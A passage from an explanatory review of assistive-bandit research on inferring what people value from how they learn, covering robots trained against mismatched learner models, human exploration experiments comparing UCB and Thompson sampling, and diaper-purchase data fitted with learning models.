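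| Robot trained for | Epsilon-greedy person | Win-stay-lose-shift person | Thompson person | UCL person | Gittins person | Expert person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | **2.13** | 0.94 | 0.33 | 1.76 | −1.09 | 0.24 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | −0.60 | **3.75** | 0.66 | −1.19 | −0.28 | 1.17 |
| Thompson | −2.18 | 0.80 | **0.60** | 2.51 | −0.77 | 1.24 |
| UCL | −2.20 | 0.10 | 0.44 | **2.43** | −0.85 | 1.28 |
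| Gittins | −0.11 | −2.21 | −1.53 | 0.74 | **−0.71** | −3.09 |
| Expert | −3.95 | −1.97 | −0.19 | 1.28 | −1.50 | **1.46** |

Bold marks the right model. Confusing the UCL and Thompson sampling learners with each other did almost no harm. A UCL learner gained 2.43 from the robot trained for UCL and 2.51 from the one trained for Thompson sampling. A Thompson sampler gained 0.60 from the robot trained for Thompson sampling and 0.44 from the one trained for UCL.

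An epsilon-greedy learner fared very differently, gaining 2.13 with the right robot but losing 2.20 with the UCL robot and 2.18 with the Thompson robot. The wrong assumption therefore left her more than 4 points worse off. One likely reason, which Chan and colleagues don't test, is that Thompson samplers and UCL learners explore a lot themselves, so a robot trained for them has little need to explore. An epsilon-greedy learner tries a random arm only one time in ten, so she may settle on a poor arm early. The robot would then treat her steady requests for that arm as strong evidence that it is good.

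A wrong model of learning still tends to be better than none. The table has twenty pairings of a learner with a robot trained for some other learner. The learner did better than with the robot trained for an expert in sixteen of them, but better than with no robot in only nine. The robot trained for epsilon-greedy learners was the safest choice. It helped every learner except the Gittins planner, whose performance was already close to the best possible. The Gittins robot did the most damage. Chan and colleagues write that it hurts people "across the board", though in their table the UCL learner gains 0.74 from it.

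Small differences in the table mean little, because the robots were not perfectly trained. A perfect robot for Gittins planners would score at least 0, the score for simply obeying them, but the trained one scored −0.71. A perfect robot would also help the people it was trained for at least as much as any other robot could, yet the Thompson sampler gained slightly more from the win-stay-lose-shift robot (0.66) than from her own. Errors of this size could easily account for the extra 0.08 that the UCL learner got from the Thompson robot and the 0.16 that the Thompson sampler lost with the UCL robot, but not for the 4 points that the epsilon-greedy learner lost.

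### Why UCL and Thompson sampling look alike

UCL is itself Bayesian, so the table compares two choice rules for learners who hold the same kind of beliefs. It includes no learner without a prior, like the one Guo and colleagues study, and no Bayesian with a wrong prior, since the simulated success rates were uniform, as the prior assumed. The result therefore doesn't show that an observer can avoid choosing between UCB and Bayesian models.

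Learners with similar beliefs aren't necessarily interchangeable, however. The Gittins planner is Bayesian too, but the Thompson sampler lost 1.53 points with the robot trained for that planner.

The noise in the UCL learner may be part of the explanation. Without it, she would always take the arm with the highest limit. In the earlier example of two slot machines, Bayes-UCB scored arm B at 0.823 and arm A at 0.771, so it was certain to choose B. If the learner applies softmax to these scores with β at 4, she takes B only 55% of the time. Chan and colleagues set a "temperature" of 4, which in the usual convention divides the scores instead of multiplying them. She would then take B 50.3% of the time. On either reading, she might take either arm, as might a Thompson sampler, which takes B 38% of the time in that example.

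Several results agree with this. After five choices, it was almost as hard to tell what the Thompson sampler valued as what the UCL learner valued. The expert's robot, which corrects only random lapses, gave the UCL learner 1.28 of the 2.43 points that her own robot gave her, so smoothing out the noise in her choices seems to account for a good part of the help. Chan and colleagues also varied the randomness of epsilon-greedy learners and Thompson samplers, and found that the more predictable ones tended to be easier to assist. Across all the learners they tried, regret with assistance tended to be lower when the first five requests carried more information about the best arm (the correlation was −0.82).

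Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the expert's robot slightly harmed the Thompson sampler (−0.19), so she must have needed something besides smoothing. Gradually reducing the UCL learner's noise and checking whether the Thompson robot still helped her would settle the matter, but Chan and colleagues didn't do this. If the similarity comes from the noise, it would not extend to a strict UCB learner, whose individual choices can carry much more or much less information than a Thompson sampler's.

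### Learners and experts in small worlds

In a bandit, the observer doesn't see the learner's outcomes. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) studies an observer who does see them but doesn't know how much the learner values them. This is like watching the woman eat and seeing which plates were scorched, without knowing whether she minds.

In the simplest example, a person presses one of two buttons, and an observer tries to infer which fruit she prefers. Button A usually gives an apple and button B a banana, but with some probability the fruits are swapped. If swaps are rare, an expert shows her preference by pressing the button that usually gives the fruit she wants. If the fruits are swapped half the time, both buttons give the same odds, so an expert's presses reveal nothing about her preference. A learner's presses can still reveal hers,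 because she responds to the fruit she receives. If she presses A, receives a banana and presses A again, she probably likes bananas.

Giles and Chan extended this to a small world they designed so that an expert would behave identically under four different reward functions, which meant an observer could never distinguish them by watching an expert. When the observer watched a learner whose choices were fairly consistent (β at 5), it became almost certain of the right one within 500 attempts. In randomly generated worlds, the observer got less information from a single attempt by a learner than from one by an expert. It got more from the learner's whole record, usually after fewer than 30 attempts, because a learner reacts to a series of different experiences while an expert keeps responding in the same way.

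The learner does not always reveal more than the expert. On a five-by-five grid with a hole and two squares worth 0 to 4 points each, the learner revealed more when both chose noisily (β = 2), but less when both chose consistently (β = 10).

Giles and Chan also used the grid to test what happens when the observer assumes the wrong kind of learner. The two squares had 25 possible pairs of values, so the observer initially gave the true pair a probability of 4%. After 181 attempts, this probability had barely risen, whether the observer had mistaken a learner for an expert or an expert for a learner. The early attempts misled the observer most. When it mistook a learner for an expert, its inferences from single attempts improved as the learner came to behave like an expert. Giles and Chan think this justifies the common practice of letting people get used to a task before recording them.

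Getting the details of the learning process wrong did less harm than ignoring learning altogether. The learners differed in a parameter λ, which sets how they update their estimate of each move's value. At λ = 0, a learner uses the next reward plus her existing estimate of what comes after it, while at λ = 1 she uses all the rewards she actually collected from that point on. When the true λ was 0.5, an observer who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 still gave the true pair of rewards a probability of at least 20%, five times the starting probability. Only the most extreme mismatches were about as bad as ignoring learning.

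This result is encouraging for an observer who knows roughly how someone learns, but getting λ wrong is a fairly mild error. All the learners started with the same estimates, chose by softmax, and had a β that the observer knew. None had an exploration bonus or a Bayesian prior. Together with the epsilon-greedy learner's losses, the result suggests that an error within a family of learning rules matters much less than an error about how the learner explores, although nobody has tested both kinds of error in the same setting.

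### Later tests

Lawrence Chan began work on the assistive bandit in June 2017 and put the paper online in January 2019, according to his retrospective, *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*. He ran a slower, exact method for hours to confirm that some of the trained robots were optimal. He thinks nobody in AI safety has really built on the paper, mainly because models in which a person and a robot act together proved too hard to apply to large systems. In a companion post, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, he calls the failure with the greedy learner the main result, worries that the setting was too simple to be interesting, and says that an application to real human data would have made the paper much stronger.

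Later theory and simulations also bear on this question. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) extends the assistive bandit to people who dislike risk by letting the robot see which class of reward each pull produced. In random worlds and a driving task, *Human irrationality* compared observers who knew an agent's type of irrationality with observers who assumed Boltzmann noise. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann noise did far more harm than any of the irrationalities did when the observer knew about them. For example, an agent that looks only four steps ahead may walk to a small reward because it can't see a larger one further off. The Boltzmann observer concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more.

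Hong and Bhatia (2022) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They confirm that a small, carefully chosen error in the model of a person can ruin the inference, but they also find reasonable assumptions under which the error in the inferred rewards grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. They checked this with both human and simulated data. Another option is to avoid assuming a model. The method in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), like that of Shah and colleagues, learns the link between behaviour and rewards from examples, so it requires examples of behaviour whose rewards are already known.

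#### Learners who misperceive their rewards

An observer could have the choice rule and the prior right and still be wrong about what the learner perceives. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a Thompson sampler who registers a success as a success with probability *u* and a failure as a success with probability *v*. An arm with a true success rate μ then appears to her to succeed at the rate

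$$\nu = u\mu + v(1 - \mu)$$

She makes each choice with the same probability as an unbiased learner who has the same prior and whose arms really succeed at these rates. An observer who sees only the choices can't tell the two apart, however long the record. If *u* is 0.9 and *v* is 0.3, arms that succeed 80% and 40% of the time appear to succeed 78% and 54% of the time. An observer who assumes accurate perception would estimate the gap as 0.24 instead of 0.4. That observer would still rank the arms correctly, but would rank them backwards if *v* were larger than *u*.

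How much this matters depends on what the reward is. The woman's own impression is arguably the right answer if the observer wants to know how much she enjoys her lunch, but it isn't if the observer wants to know which lunch keeps her healthy.

Biechy and colleagues also model confirmation bias, in which the learner discounts an arm's failures more heavily the better she thinks of it. They prove that she may choose an inferior arm for ever, registering every pull as a success. The proof requires slightly more sceptical priors for the other arms than Chan and colleagues' uniform ones. It is an open problem whether an observer could detect this bias just by watching, but one who can interfere may be able to detect it by making the favoured arm fail many times in a row. An unbiased learner gives up on the arm, while a biased one who was already confident in it keeps choosing it. In the canteen,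 someone would have to serve the woman scorched curry for days to see whether she still ordered it. Biechy and colleagues tested their results in simulations and with a small language model, not with people.

#### Tests with people

*Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018) is the closest study with real people to Chan and colleagues' experiment. In it, 52 people played a game with six slot machines for 30 pulls at a time. Players named their choice, saw a program's suggestion, and then chose freely. The four programs were UCB1, a variant of UCB1 whose bonus shrinks to zero by the last pull, and two epsilon-greedy programs, one choosing at random 10% of the time and the other 90%.

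Pandya and colleagues grouped the players by how they had played without help. Twenty-one tried nearly every machine and then settled down. Of these, 57% got their best score with the shrinking-bonus adviser, which behaves the same way, and 7% with the mostly greedy one. The other 31 kept trying all the machines. Of these, 39% got their best score with the mostly greedy adviser, whose choices spread over the machines in a similar pattern, and 16% with the shrinking-bonus one.

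These figures suggest that real people, too, do better with an assistant that suits their way of exploring. But the researchers sorted the players by hand, luck has a large effect on the best score in such short games, and the second group's average regret was about the same with either adviser. The advisers also based their suggestions on rewards they could see, so none of them had to infer what a player valued. Players switched to the suggested machine about once in 30 pulls, yet the suggestions changed what they chose later. When an observer also gives advice, the choices it records therefore partly reflect that advice.

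In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) fitted a model of learning to real people. They trained a neural network on the movements of 12 volunteers who were getting used to steering a robot arm by hand gestures, and did not assume Bayesian updates. The robot then used this model to teach ten other people, altering their commands to make its quirks more obvious. They steered better than when they practised alone. These people were learning how the arm moved, and the researchers told them the goal, so the study didn't infer anyone's values. Tian and colleagues used only simulation to compare their method with a robot that ignored learning. That robot did too little to change the simulated person's mind, and eventually just carried out her commands.

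None of these studies takes the choices of real people who are finding out what they like, infers their values under rival models of learning, and checks the answers. Checking them is hard because nobody knows a person's true enjoyment in advance. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023) offers a partial solution. Its participants rated comics during a bandit session, so the rewards were their own reactions rather than numbers set by an experimenter. The study used the ratings to test whether people's preferences change within a session. Researchers could use similar ratings to score an observer that sees only which comics people choose, although if tastes do shift that quickly, every model that assumes fixed values would be wrong in another way.

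## Which learning model fits human choices

Psychologists who study exploration usually reward people with points. A player chooses between slot machines on a screen, and both the player and the researchers see how many points each pull gives. As long as the player wants points, the researchers don't have to infer what the player values, so they can test the learning model. They often test whether people add a bonus to the estimated value of options they know little about, as in UCB, or choose as if they had drawn a value for each option at random from their beliefs and picked the highest, as in Thompson sampling.

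### Telling a bonus from a random draw

Both rules lead people to try uncertain options, so counting how often people do this can't tell the rules apart. The rules differ in how choices change when uncertainty changes.

Suppose a player has Gaussian beliefs about two machines, with means $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. A Thompson sampler draws one value for each machine and takes the higher. The difference between the two draws also follows a bell curve, with mean $V = Q_1 - Q_2$ and a standard deviation that combines the two uncertainties. The player takes machine 1 when this difference is above zero, which happens with probability

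$$P(1) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{V}{TU}\right), \qquad TU = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$$

Here Φ is the cumulative bell curve and *TU* stands for total uncertainty.

A UCB player adds a bonus of γ standard deviations to each mean. People's choices are noisy, so researchers also add Gaussian noise with standard deviation λ to the difference between the scores. The probability is then

$$P(1) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{V + \gamma\, RU}{\lambda}\right), \qquad RU = \sigma_1 - \sigma_2$$

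where *RU* is relative uncertainty.

On a graph of how often the player chooses machine 1 against its apparent lead *V*, a Thompson sampler's curve always passes through 50% when the machines look equally good, and it flattens as total uncertainty grows. A UCB player's curve keeps its steepness but shifts sideways in favour of the more uncertain machine. *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration* (Gershman, 2017) used this difference between a change of slope and a change of bias to separate the two families.

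Suppose machine 1 looks better by 1 point, and the player's uncertainty is 1 for that machine and 3 for the other. The Thompson sampler takes machine 1 with probability Φ(1/√10), or 62%. With γ and λ both at 1, the UCB player takes it with probability Φ(1 + 1 − 3), or 16%. Other combinations of uncertainty give:

| Uncertainty about the better-looking machine | Uncertainty about the other | Thompson sampler takes the better-looking one | UCB player takes it |
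|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 76% | 84% |
| 3 | 3 | 59% | 84% |
| 1 | 3 | 62% | 16% |
| 3 | 1 | 62% | 99.9% |

An experiment has to include several of these combinations. A UCB player with a smaller bonus (γ = 0.34) would take the better-looking machine 62% of the time in the third row, the same as the Thompson sampler. In the fourth row, the UCB player would take it 95% of the time, while the Thompson sampler would stay at 62%.

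One way to create the combinations is to label each machine as "safe", meaning it pays the same amount every time, or "risky", meaning its payments vary. People chose between machines labelled this way in *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*. Two risky machines have more total uncertainty than two safe ones, but the same relative uncertainty. Swapping the positions of a risky machine and a safe one reverses the relative uncertainty without changing the total.

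### Both effects at once

Gershman's regression puts the two effects into one formula, which *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* (2020) gives as

$$P(1) = \Phi\!\left(w_1 V + w_2\, RU + w_3 \frac{V}{TU}\right)$$

The researchers estimate the three weights from a player's choices. If $w_3$ is zero, the formula is the UCB rule above, with $w_1 = 1/\lambda$ and $w_2 = \gamma/\lambda$, so $w_2/w_1$ is the size of the bonus. If $w_2$ and $w_3$ are both zero, noise is the only source of exploration. The researchers call the case where $w_2$ is zero pure Thompson sampling, though the exact Thompson formula also requires $w_1 = 0$ and $w_3 = 1$.

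In two experiments, Gershman found both a shift and a flattening, so a hybrid of the two rules described people's choices best. A later study of 31 people used the formula above to model their choices and found separate brain correlates for relative and total uncertainty. This makes it less likely that the two terms describe a single process.

The uncertainties in the regression are not measurements of what a player feels. Researchers calculate them by assuming that the player is an ideal Bayesian with a known prior. *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters* describes the calculation for 44 of Gershman's players. The prior for each machine has mean 0 and variance 100, and the rewards have a noise variance of 10. After one reward, the estimate moves by

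$$\frac{100}{100 + 10} \approx 0.91$$

of the distance from the prior mean to the reward, and the standard deviation falls from 10 to 3.0. A second pull of the same machine lowers it to 2.2. These numbers depend only on how often the player has pulled the machine, so total uncertainty falls steadily within a game. A player who became more consistent simply through settling into each game would therefore look partly like a Thompson sampler. The safe and risky labels help here, because they change uncertainty in a way that doesn't depend on how long the game has lasted.

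A hybrid model makes it harder for an observer to infer what someone values, because a person who picks the less familiar option may like it better, may be influenced by a bonus for uncertainty, or may have randomly drawn an unusually high value for it.

### Deciding what the player knows

When people choose freely, they pull the better machine more often and so know more about it. High estimated value then coincides with low uncertainty, which makes it hard to tell which of the two drives the next choice. In 2014, Wilson and colleagues introduced the horizon task, which removes this link by dictating the first few choices.

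*Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* describes the task. Each game has two machines that give different numbers of points on average, and the points vary around each average with a standard deviation of 8. The computer dictates the first four pulls, and the player then makes either one free choice or six. The dictated pulls show the player one result from one machine and three from the other in some games, and two from each in the rest.

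These conditions give two simple measures, which *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* defines without any learning model:

- Directed exploration is the increase, from short games to long ones, in how often players pick the machine they have seen less of, after an unequal start.
- Random exploration is the increase in how often they pick the machine with the lower average, after an equal start.

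The short games serve as a baseline because a player with one choice left can't use anything she learns from it. If she still picks the less familiar machine, *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* attributes this to her attitude to ambiguity. Subtracting the baseline removes the effect of that attitude, along with her ordinary inconsistency.

Wilson and colleagues found that people use both directed and random exploration. In their review of earlier work, Reverdy and colleagues describe the result as a choice based on each option's estimated average plus an "ambiguity bonus" that depends on the value of the information. Magnetic stimulation of the right frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, affected directed exploration but not random exploration. People's impatience about future rewards also correlated only with directed exploration. This makes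 sense if the bonus reflects the later use of information, since an impatient person has less reason to seek information for later use.

The simplest versions of both models fail to predict the effect of the horizon. Suppose a player has seen two payments from each machine, has no prior opinion, and finds one machine 8 points behind. Her uncertainty about each machine is 5.7 points, so her total uncertainty is 8. A Thompson sampler then picks the worse-looking machine 16% of the time, whether one choice remains or six. UCB1 also ignores how many rounds are left. Only a planner's rule would itself produce more exploration in the longer game, although researchers can imitate this by fitting a separate bonus and noise level for each horizon.

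*Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* (2026) provides further evidence that people plan to some extent. It modelled choices with a formal planning model and found that people gave positive weight both to immediate value and to information they could use later. When a new option appeared, people explored it, then explored less as its value became clear.

The canteen observer would therefore need to know how long the woman expects to keep the job.

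### Habit and changing rewards

In a restless bandit, the machines' average payouts drift over time, so what a player has learned goes out of date and exploring remains useful. Daw and colleagues found no uncertainty bonus in people's choices on a task of this kind in 2006, but later studies often found one.

In *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* (2020), 31 healthy men played a restless four-armed bandit once each on a placebo, L-dopa (which the body turns into dopamine) and haloperidol (which blocks a type of dopamine receptor). The best-fitting model had Bayesian learning, an exploration bonus, random noise and a tendency to repeat the last choice.

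The tendency to repeat choices may explain why an uncertainty bonus is easy to miss. In a restless bandit, the arm a player has just pulled is usually the one she knows best, so habit favours that arm while the bonus favours the others. Suppose the standard deviation of her estimate is 2 points for that arm and 4 for another, and her bonus is half the standard deviation. The bonus then favours the other arm by 1 point. If habit is also worth 1 point, the two effects cancel, and a researcher whose model has no habit term would conclude that uncertainty doesn't influence her.

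The opposite error is also possible, because a player who switches whenever a machine disappoints her will often land on one she knows less well, and so appear curious. For an observer trying to infer her values, leaving out a habit term is at least as serious as leaving out an exploration bonus. Without the habit term, repeated orders of curry would count in full as evidence of how much she likes it.

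L-dopa reduced the men's directed exploration, although the points were worth the same to them as on the placebo. An observer who measured their exploration bonus on the placebo and assumed it stayed the same would have misread their choices on L-dopa.

*Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration* (2025) found that people's choices in restless bandits usually fit Bayesian updating better than a rule that moves the estimate by a constant fraction of each prediction error. A Bayesian learner corrects its estimate more when it is less certain. In a harder task, where one choice determines which options come next, the Bayesian update did not fit better. The paper suggests that tracking so many uncertainties may be too demanding. The exploration bonus in this task was generally above zero, but in some comparisons it was unclear whether a model needed one.

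### Curiosity about what, exactly

It would be convenient for an observer if people's curiosity, like UCB1's bonus, depended only on how often they had tried an option.

Two recent studies disagree about which learning model fits human choices. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* (2026), people explored a simulated environment by choosing between pairs of tables. Their uncertainty about each table predicted their choices better than how much they could expect to learn from it or how little they had seen of it. People tended to choose the table they had already seen more often, because they kept returning to tables that were hard to learn. An observer who calculated a UCB bonus from the number of times each table had been seen would therefore have given the larger bonus to the table people tended not to choose. When people were very unsure about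 both tables, they avoided the more uncertain one.

*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025), by contrast, found that seeking novelty best explained most people's choices. Seeking information came second, ahead of seeking surprises and of exploring without any such drive. Researchers fitted the four models to two-thirds of the participants and used them to predict the choices of the rest. The tasks differ enough that both results could be right, in which case the observer needs to know which kind of situation a person is in.

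Older work had found signs of both attraction to uncertainty and avoidance of it. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2012), in *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More*, called the evidence for a bonus mixed and proposed that people have conflicting motives to learn about the unknown and to avoid it because it may be dangerous. On this view, an average bonus near zero needn't mean people are indifferent to uncertainty. The bonus may also be part of the prior, as in *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* (2008), where the best-fitting model gave unfamiliar options a higher starting value.

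*Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity* compared Thompson sampling and UCB directly, giving both models an extra bonus for novel options and a fixed chance of choosing completely at random. The Thompson version fitted better, as the researchers had predicted. Its advantage over the UCB version was clear (effect size 0.39) but smaller than its advantage over Thompson sampling without the two additions (0.84). Omitting the additions therefore seems to have hurt the fit more than using UCB instead of Thompson sampling. Because the winning model includes a novelty bonus, its success is little evidence that people choose without bonuses. People also made more completely random choices when they had more choices still to make.

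### When there are too many options to try

Nobody can learn about dozens of options separately. *Similarities and differences in spatial and non-spatial cognitive maps* describes a model for this case that combines a Bayesian update with a UCB choice rule. The update is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar options have similar rewards, so a reward from one option also changes the estimates for options like it. The learner then adds an uncertainty bonus to each estimate and applies softmax to the totals.

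Suppose the learner expects every option to pay 50 points, give or take 10, and rewards from the same option vary by 5. She believes that neighbouring options have a correlation of 0.8 and that distant ones are unrelated. She tries one option and it pays 70. With a bonus of two standard deviations, the scores are:

| Option | Estimate | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one she tried | 66.0 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
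| Its neighbour | 62.8 | 7.0 | 76.8 |
| A distant option | 50.0 | 10.0 | 70.0 |

The neighbour has the highest score. If the first option had given a reward of 30, the scores would have been 42.9, 51.2 and 70, and the distant option would have had the highest score. An observer can therefore infer something about the reward she has just received from where she goes next. An observer who assumed that she learns about every option separately would miss this, because under that assumption she would know equally little about the neighbour and the distant option.

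Reverdy and colleagues tested their stochastic UCL rule on people in a task of this type, with arms laid out in space. They found that people's performance fell into a few categories and the rule could reproduce each one with a small number of parameters. The rule is therefore flexible enough to describe people, but this result is weaker evidence that people follow it, since a different rule might reproduce the same categories.

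The earlier studies that Reverdy and colleagues review show how much the best-fitting model depends on which models a researcher considers, since a comparison can rank only the models it includes. Acuña and colleagues concluded that people in certain bandit tasks behave like Gittins planners with limited memory who look only a few steps ahead. Steyvers and colleagues found that individuals differ in how far they use optimal models or simple shortcuts. Lee and colleagues proposed that a hidden mental state determines whether a person explores or exploits. Zhang and colleagues found that, of the models they compared, the best was the knowledge gradient, which values an option partly by how much one more observation would improve later choices.

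### Whether the fitted numbers mean anything

A fitted bonus is useful to an observer only if it reflects something real about the person. The standard check, called parameter recovery, is to simulate players with known settings, fit the model to their choices, and see whether the estimates match those settings. In model recovery, researchers simulate players from several models and check that the model that generated each player's choices also fits them best.

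Short records make recovery difficult. A researcher needs about 65 choices made under the same conditions to distinguish a player who takes the better-looking machine 62% of the time from one who takes it half the time, if the 12-point difference is to equal two standard errors. But a player's beliefs change after every pull, so no two choices in an ordinary game are made under quite the same conditions.

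Broad measures of exploration can't separate its causes either. *Beyond reward learning deficits* (2025) simulated 10,000 Bayesian learners on a restless bandit with three arms, varying how much weight they gave to uncertainty and how noisy their choices were. A second program then labelled each choice as exploring or exploiting. More weight on uncertainty and more noise both increased the share of exploring. So a researcher who knows only that one person explores more than another can't tell whether that person is more curious or less consistent. Methods that use the conditions of each choice, such as Gershman's regression and the horizon task, are more likely to separate the two.

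Changes in learning can also look like changes in exploration. *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* reports that people explore differently when they have to hurry, but cautions that its model fits may not show whether haste affected the choice rule or what people had learned before choosing. It suggests asking players what rewards they expect. Researchers could then measure beliefs directly and would only have to infer the choice rule from the choices.

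Some choices that researchers record as random may have a regular cause. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (2026) builds on the finding that people seem to increase their decision noise when this benefits them, and examines how much of that noise has a regular cause. For example, if a player gives too much weight to her latest reward, her choices will look noisy under a model that weights all rewards equally, although she would choose the same way again after the same history. An observer who discovered the cause could use those choices as evidence instead of discarding them as lapses.

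Studies that use the same regression don't always measure the same thing. In the study with safe and risky machines, the researchers replaced *V/TU* with the sign of *V*, divided by *TU*, because the model then converged more easily and fitted better on separate data. When total uncertainty is √10, the original term is 0.32 if a machine leads by 1 point and 0.03 if it leads by 0.1, while the new term is 0.32 in both cases. The new term still makes choices less consistent as uncertainty grows, but the formula for Thompson sampling no longer follows from it.

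That study also followed people for weeks, and in every condition they became more likely to choose the machine with the higher expected value. A Boltzmann observer with a fixed β would mistake this growing consistency for growing gaps in value between the options. One response is to let the parameters change over time, as in the reanalysis of Gershman's 44 players, which used a trained neural network to estimate each player's changing parameters.

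Using a slot-machine game to interpret the woman's lunches, as suggested earlier, requires measures of exploration that agree across tasks. These measures could easily disagree if each depends on the details of its own task. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* (2025) is partly reassuring. According to its full title, researchers could measure exploration across tasks when they used a model of the choices, but the results had no link to personality or psychiatric questionnaires. The most common tasks in this field are the two-armed bandit, the restless bandit and the horizon task, all of which pay abstract rewards for pressing buttons. Agreement among them would support applying an exploration bonus estimated in one game to another, but it would give much weaker support for applying that bonus to food choices.

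### Letting the data suggest the rule

All these comparisons start from rules that people have already proposed. Another approach is to train a flexible neural network on people's choices and then look for a short formula that behaves like the network. *Interpretable abstractions of artificial neural networks predict behavior and neural activity* (2026) does this for a task in which people gathered information by sampling dots from patches. Like UCB, the resulting formulas calculate the value of exploring from the number of samples already taken.

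The researchers then applied the formulas to a different experiment, in which 89 people played a two-armed bandit for points. They replaced the number of dots with the number of pulls. The formulas predicted the players' choices better than UCB did, possibly because they included a constant that ordinary UCB lacks. The researchers also tested UCB with such a constant to check whether the shape of the bonus made the difference.

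If people's bonuses depend on the number of pulls but follow a different curve from UCB's, an observer can still calculate them from the record of choices. The observer would then need the new curve to recover the gaps. Using UCB's curve could make even the ratios between gaps wrong, as happens when an observer confuses an optimistic prior with a bonus. But the new formulas came from people's average tendencies in laboratory tasks, and their success on a second dataset is only early evidence that they apply more widely.

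### Diapers, where nobody set the rewards

In most of these experiments, the instructions determine what counts as a reward. *Competing cognitive pressures on human exploration* (2026) provides an unusually clear example, a two-armed bandit whose outcomes are shades of colour with no value in themselves. In one condition, researchers named a target colour at the start and rewarded players for getting close to it. In another, they revealed the target only after the player had finished sampling, so until then no outcome was better than any other. Tasks like these can show how people learn and choose when the researcher knows the rewards, but they don't test whether an observer who sees only the choices would infer the right values.

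Shopping records come closer to the observer's real problem. Lin, Zhang and Hauser (2014), in *Learning from Experience, Simply*, studied American households that had just started buying diapers. New parents know little about how well each brand will suit their baby, and learn by using it. The researchers knew the prices and which brands people bought, but not how satisfied people were with them.

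They compared several learning models. All but one use Bayesian updating:

- Households that don't learn at all choose by their initial beliefs and the price.
- Myopic households are greedy Bayesians. They take the brand that currently looks best, allowing for its price and for temporary influences that the researcher can't see.
- Index households add a bonus for what they could still learn about a brand. The bonus comes from Whittle's index, which extends the Gittins index to options whose appeal also changes for outside reasons, such as a sale.
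- Near-optimal planners consider all the brands and all future purchases together, as accurately as a computer can manage.
- One-step planners think only one purchase ahead.

The index rule has the same form as UCB. In simulations, it earned almost the same total as the near-optimal planner. When two brands looked equally good at first and outside influences were small, the index rule earned 3.544, the planner 3.547, and the myopic rule 3.352. When outside influences were large, looking ahead brought almost no benefit.

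The data covered 262 households and 3,379 purchases. Lin and colleagues fitted the models to half of the households and used the results to predict the purchases of the other half. The table gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model assigned to the brand that a household in the second half actually bought, which follows from the published fit statistics. It also gives each brand's estimated true quality:

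| Model | Probability given to actual purchases | Pampers | Huggies | Luvs | Lead of Huggies over Pampers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 33.8% | – | – | – | – |
| Myopic | 53.1% | 3.9 | 5.9 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| One-step planner | 54.6% | 4.0 | 6.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Index rule | 54.2% | 3.7 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Near-optimal planner | 54.2% | 3.6 | 7.9 | 2.5 | 4.3 |

The index rule and full planning fit equally well and lead to similar estimates of what people value. In this case, at least, an observer could use the index rule, which is simpler and took 1.4 seconds to evaluate, compared with 104 seconds for full planning. Lin and colleagues think the index rule is also the more plausible description of a person, but they claim only that households behave as if they used it.

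The myopic model ranks the brands in the same order but gives Huggies less than half the lead. Part of this gap could arise because the models don't measure quality on exactly the same scale. Dividing each lead by the model's estimate of price sensitivity converts it to a price difference. The lead is then about 15 for the myopic model, 31 for the index rule and 28 for the near-optimal planner, so the myopic model's lead is still roughly half that of the other two.

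How well the models predict purchases can't settle which figure is right. The models that plan far ahead predict each purchase about a percentage point better than the myopic model. But the one-step planner predicts at least as well as they do, and its estimate of Huggies' lead is about 15 in price terms, like the myopic model's. The estimates are also too imprecise to firmly establish that the true figure differs between the models, since the standard error for the quality of Huggies is 5.1 under the index rule and 2.2 under near-optimal planning.

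Lin and colleagues chose households that were likely to look ahead, keeping only those that had bought diapers at least five times and had never bought a store brand. In another model that allowed two types of household, about 77% looked ahead and the rest were myopic. The myopic model did better for a random selection of buyers than for these frequent ones.

The models also assume that every household would find a given brand equally good on average once it knew enough, and they contain no habit term. If one family settles on Pampers and another on Huggies, the models can explain this only by different experiences, although the families' babies may have different needs or the parents may have stopped thinking about the choice. Repeat purchases rose from 74% of early purchases to 85% of purchases after the thirteenth, which fits learning but would also fit habit. Some of the large improvement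 from 34% to 53% may therefore come from lasting differences between families rather than learning. Nobody can check the estimates against how satisfied the parents actually were, because the only record of that is what they bought next.
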